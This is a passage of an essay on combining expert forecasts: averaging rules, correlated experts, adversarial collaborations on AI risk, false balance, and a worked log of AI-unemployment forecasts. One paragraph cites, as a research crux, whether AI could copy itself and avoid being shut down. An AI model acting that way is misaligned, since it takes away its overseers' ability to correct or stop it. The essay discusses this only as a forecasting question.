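Researchers usually want to reduce a set of forecasts to one number, and the method they use can change the result a lot. If ten people forecast growth of 2.5% and one forecasts 30%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is 5%. The median better describes a typical expert's forecast, but the mean may be more useful to a government that would have to deal with the consequences if the highest forecast were right.

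Probabilities raise the same problem. If one expert gives mass unemployment a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the simple average is 5.5%. A popular alternative is to convert each probability to odds (1 to 9 and 1 to 99), multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 3.2%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses these numbers to argue for the simple average. Neither rule is right in every case, but a writer who chooses between them after seeing the answers can nearly halve the reported risk.

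There are two common ways to average forecasts that give probabilities for a range of outcomes. Suppose one economist expects unemployment of about 5% in 2035 and another expects about 15%, each give or take a point. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast with two humps, in which 5% and 15% are both likely and 10% is very unlikely. Averaging their quantiles, such as the level that each economist thinks unemployment has a 90% chance of staying below, gives a single hump around 10%, give or take a point. This second forecast assigns a high probability to an outcome that both economists consider nearly impossible.

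Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that averaging forecasters' probabilities and averaging their quantiles always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles gives a narrower range. That can be an advantage when forecasters broadly agree and each is too cautious. But Cooke (2022) tested quantile averaging on data from 49 studies of expert judgement in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, and its ranges failed a standard test of accuracy in 28 of them. Because experts disagree so much about AI, averaging probabilities seems safer.

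Combining forecasts works best when the forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. Experts who read the same papers tend to be wrong in the same direction. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts a group of similar ones is worth. If all of them are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation, the formula is

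**Equivalent independent experts = number of experts ÷ (1 + (number of experts − 1) × correlation)**

INSEAD Knowledge cites research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, ten managers would be worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. If the correlation were 0.2, ten would be worth 3.6.

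Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of AI's economic effects, but it is probably high among the several that use Acemoglu's method or inputs. A reader can partly correct for it by grouping forecasts that share a method or key input and counting each group once.

A median can also hide a split among experts. If six economists expect 5% unemployment and five expect 15%, the median is 5%. If one of the six switches to 15%, the median rises to 15%. Tawil divides the debate about AI and work into three views, and no single median could describe all three. Reporting the share of experts above a threshold (here, five of eleven above 10%) shows the split.

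### Adversarial collaboration

A survey can show that experts are split into two groups without showing why. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The largest attempt to do this for AI was about existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad), not the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

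The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they converged so little.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap on average. AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong crux, so a few years of surprising growth or job figures probably wouldn't settle the argument about catastrophe.

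The project did show where the two sides differ. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Averaging the two sides' final risk estimates would have given about 10%, or 1.7% with the method based on odds. Neither figure represents either side's view or shows where they agreed and disagreed.

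Other adversarial collaborations have had somewhat better results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About a third had changed their views, a quarter hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Most rated the research highly. But Isch and colleagues had contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the true record is probably worse.

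The closest equivalent on AI and the economy is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow diffusion, wrote it with three forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. At a workshop that July, some of them had spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none.

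They agreed that people would probably still be employed to do most things in early 2029, and that nothing would be normal if AI able to do virtually everything people can do were in use within a decade. On that second point, as Cunningham argues, their disagreement is about AI, not economics. However, they defined such AI as better than people at moving to new tasks, which rules out most of the bottlenecks economists worry about.

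They also agreed that AI wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Within a year, though, AI was producing new results in mathematics with little or no human help. Opponents can share a mistake, and their agreement is less reassuring when they all work from the same evidence. The statement also leaves out the most useful part of an adversarial collaboration, which is specifying what would change their minds, though they planned to develop measures that would distinguish their two futures.

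### False balance

Adversarial collaborations put equal numbers of experts on each side, which is a good way to examine a disagreement but doesn't show how many experts hold each view. A journalist who quotes one supporter and one opponent creates the same impression of an even split, regardless of how opinion is actually divided. This false balance can mislead readers as much as quoting only one side.

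In the Chicago panel's May poll on AI and unemployment, most answers were "uncertain". Among the rest, those disagreeing with the warning outnumbered those agreeing by nearly three to one. An article that quoted one economist from each side would make the two sides look equal and leave out the most common answer.

Academics do this too. Neumark and Shirley collected summaries of the minimum-wage research from other papers and found that many describe it as divided or without consensus, as if the evidence were split about evenly. In their own count, negative estimates outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. A cautious author may find "the evidence is mixed" easier to defend than a number, but that claim can also be wrong.

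The obvious remedy is to report what share of experts holds each view. Broader search results can change people's beliefs, but people can learn how common each view is only from results that reflect the whole pool of experts. A minority view may still deserve more space than its share of experts if it has better evidence or would matter more if true, provided that readers know it is a minority view.

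### Turning a vague question into a search

The question "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" is almost impossible to research fairly, because anyone can decide afterwards what counts as "mass" or "cause". A better question specifies an outcome, country, threshold and date, such as "Will US unemployment average at least 10% over any 12 months ending by December 2035?" The 12-month average excludes a brief spike like the one in spring 2020.

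The new question doesn't mention AI, because official statistics don't record why people are out of work. Forecasters therefore also need to answer two other questions, one about how much of any rise in unemployment they attribute to AI and one about labour-force participation, in case displaced workers stop looking for jobs.

Next come the searches, written down in pairs before running any of them:

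- "economists forecast AI will push unemployment above 10%" and "economists forecast unemployment will stay low despite AI"
- "AI job losses by 2035" and "AI job creation by 2035"
- "US unemployment forecast 2035", which favours neither answer

Adding "not" to the first search wouldn't produce a good second search, because a search engine may return much the same pages. Both searches should also get the same effort. Isch and colleagues stopped looking for papers after 50 consecutive results that didn't qualify, and a similar rule would work here.

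Every forecast then goes into a log, including inconvenient ones and ones that don't quite fit. Arguments and evidence about the present are kept separately. For example, Transformer quotes Goldman Sachs's remark that predictions of technology reducing the need for labour have "a poor track record", and Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, cites a report that found little effect of AI on unemployment so far. Both are relevant, but neither is a forecast for 2035. Arab News' *Ignore the doomsayers* mentions a US Senate committee report that does contain a 2035 forecast.

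Eight well-known forecasts are enough to show how a log works, though a real search would find many more:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Period | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median economist, Karger and colleagues | 5% unemployment | 2030 and 2050 | Neither date is 2035 |
| Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | Close to 4.1% | Ten years | No range given |
| Briggs and Dong, Goldman Sachs | Rise of about 0.6 points at the peak | About a decade | Assumes gradual adoption |
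| Amodei, Anthropic | Could reach 10–20% | By May 2030 | No probability |
| Korinek and colleagues, Anthropic | 3.9%, 4.6% or 11.9% | 2030 | Scenarios without probabilities |
| McCrory, Anthropic | No noticeable rise from AI | To July 2027 | Ends too early |
| Chicago panel | 9% agree that AI will raise unemployment substantially | Ten years | No threshold, several countries |
| Senate committee, in Arab News | AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs | Ten years | Doesn't count new jobs |

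The eight forecasts come from only five organisations, with three from Anthropic and two from Goldman Sachs. Four of them can be expressed as a single unemployment rate or range without choosing between scenarios. These run from about 4% to 20%, and the median is about 5% whether Goldman Sachs is counted once or twice.

None of the eight quotes gives the probability that unemployment will reach 10%, which is what the question asks for. The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closer, because it allows a rough guess. Its economists' pooled forecasts for 2050 centre on about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of 10% or more is about one in twenty. The real figure is probably higher, because unemployment has more room to rise than to fall. The forecasts are also for a different year from the one in the question.

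The log should also list the groups missing from it. This one has no employers outside AI and banking, no trade unions and hardly anyone from outside the US. People who expect nothing unusual are probably missing too, since few of them publish forecasts.

Finally, someone who expects the opposite answer should repeat the search with the same rules. As with the two minimum-wage reviews, comparing the logs would quickly show whether the two searchers disagree about what experts have predicted or about which experts to count.
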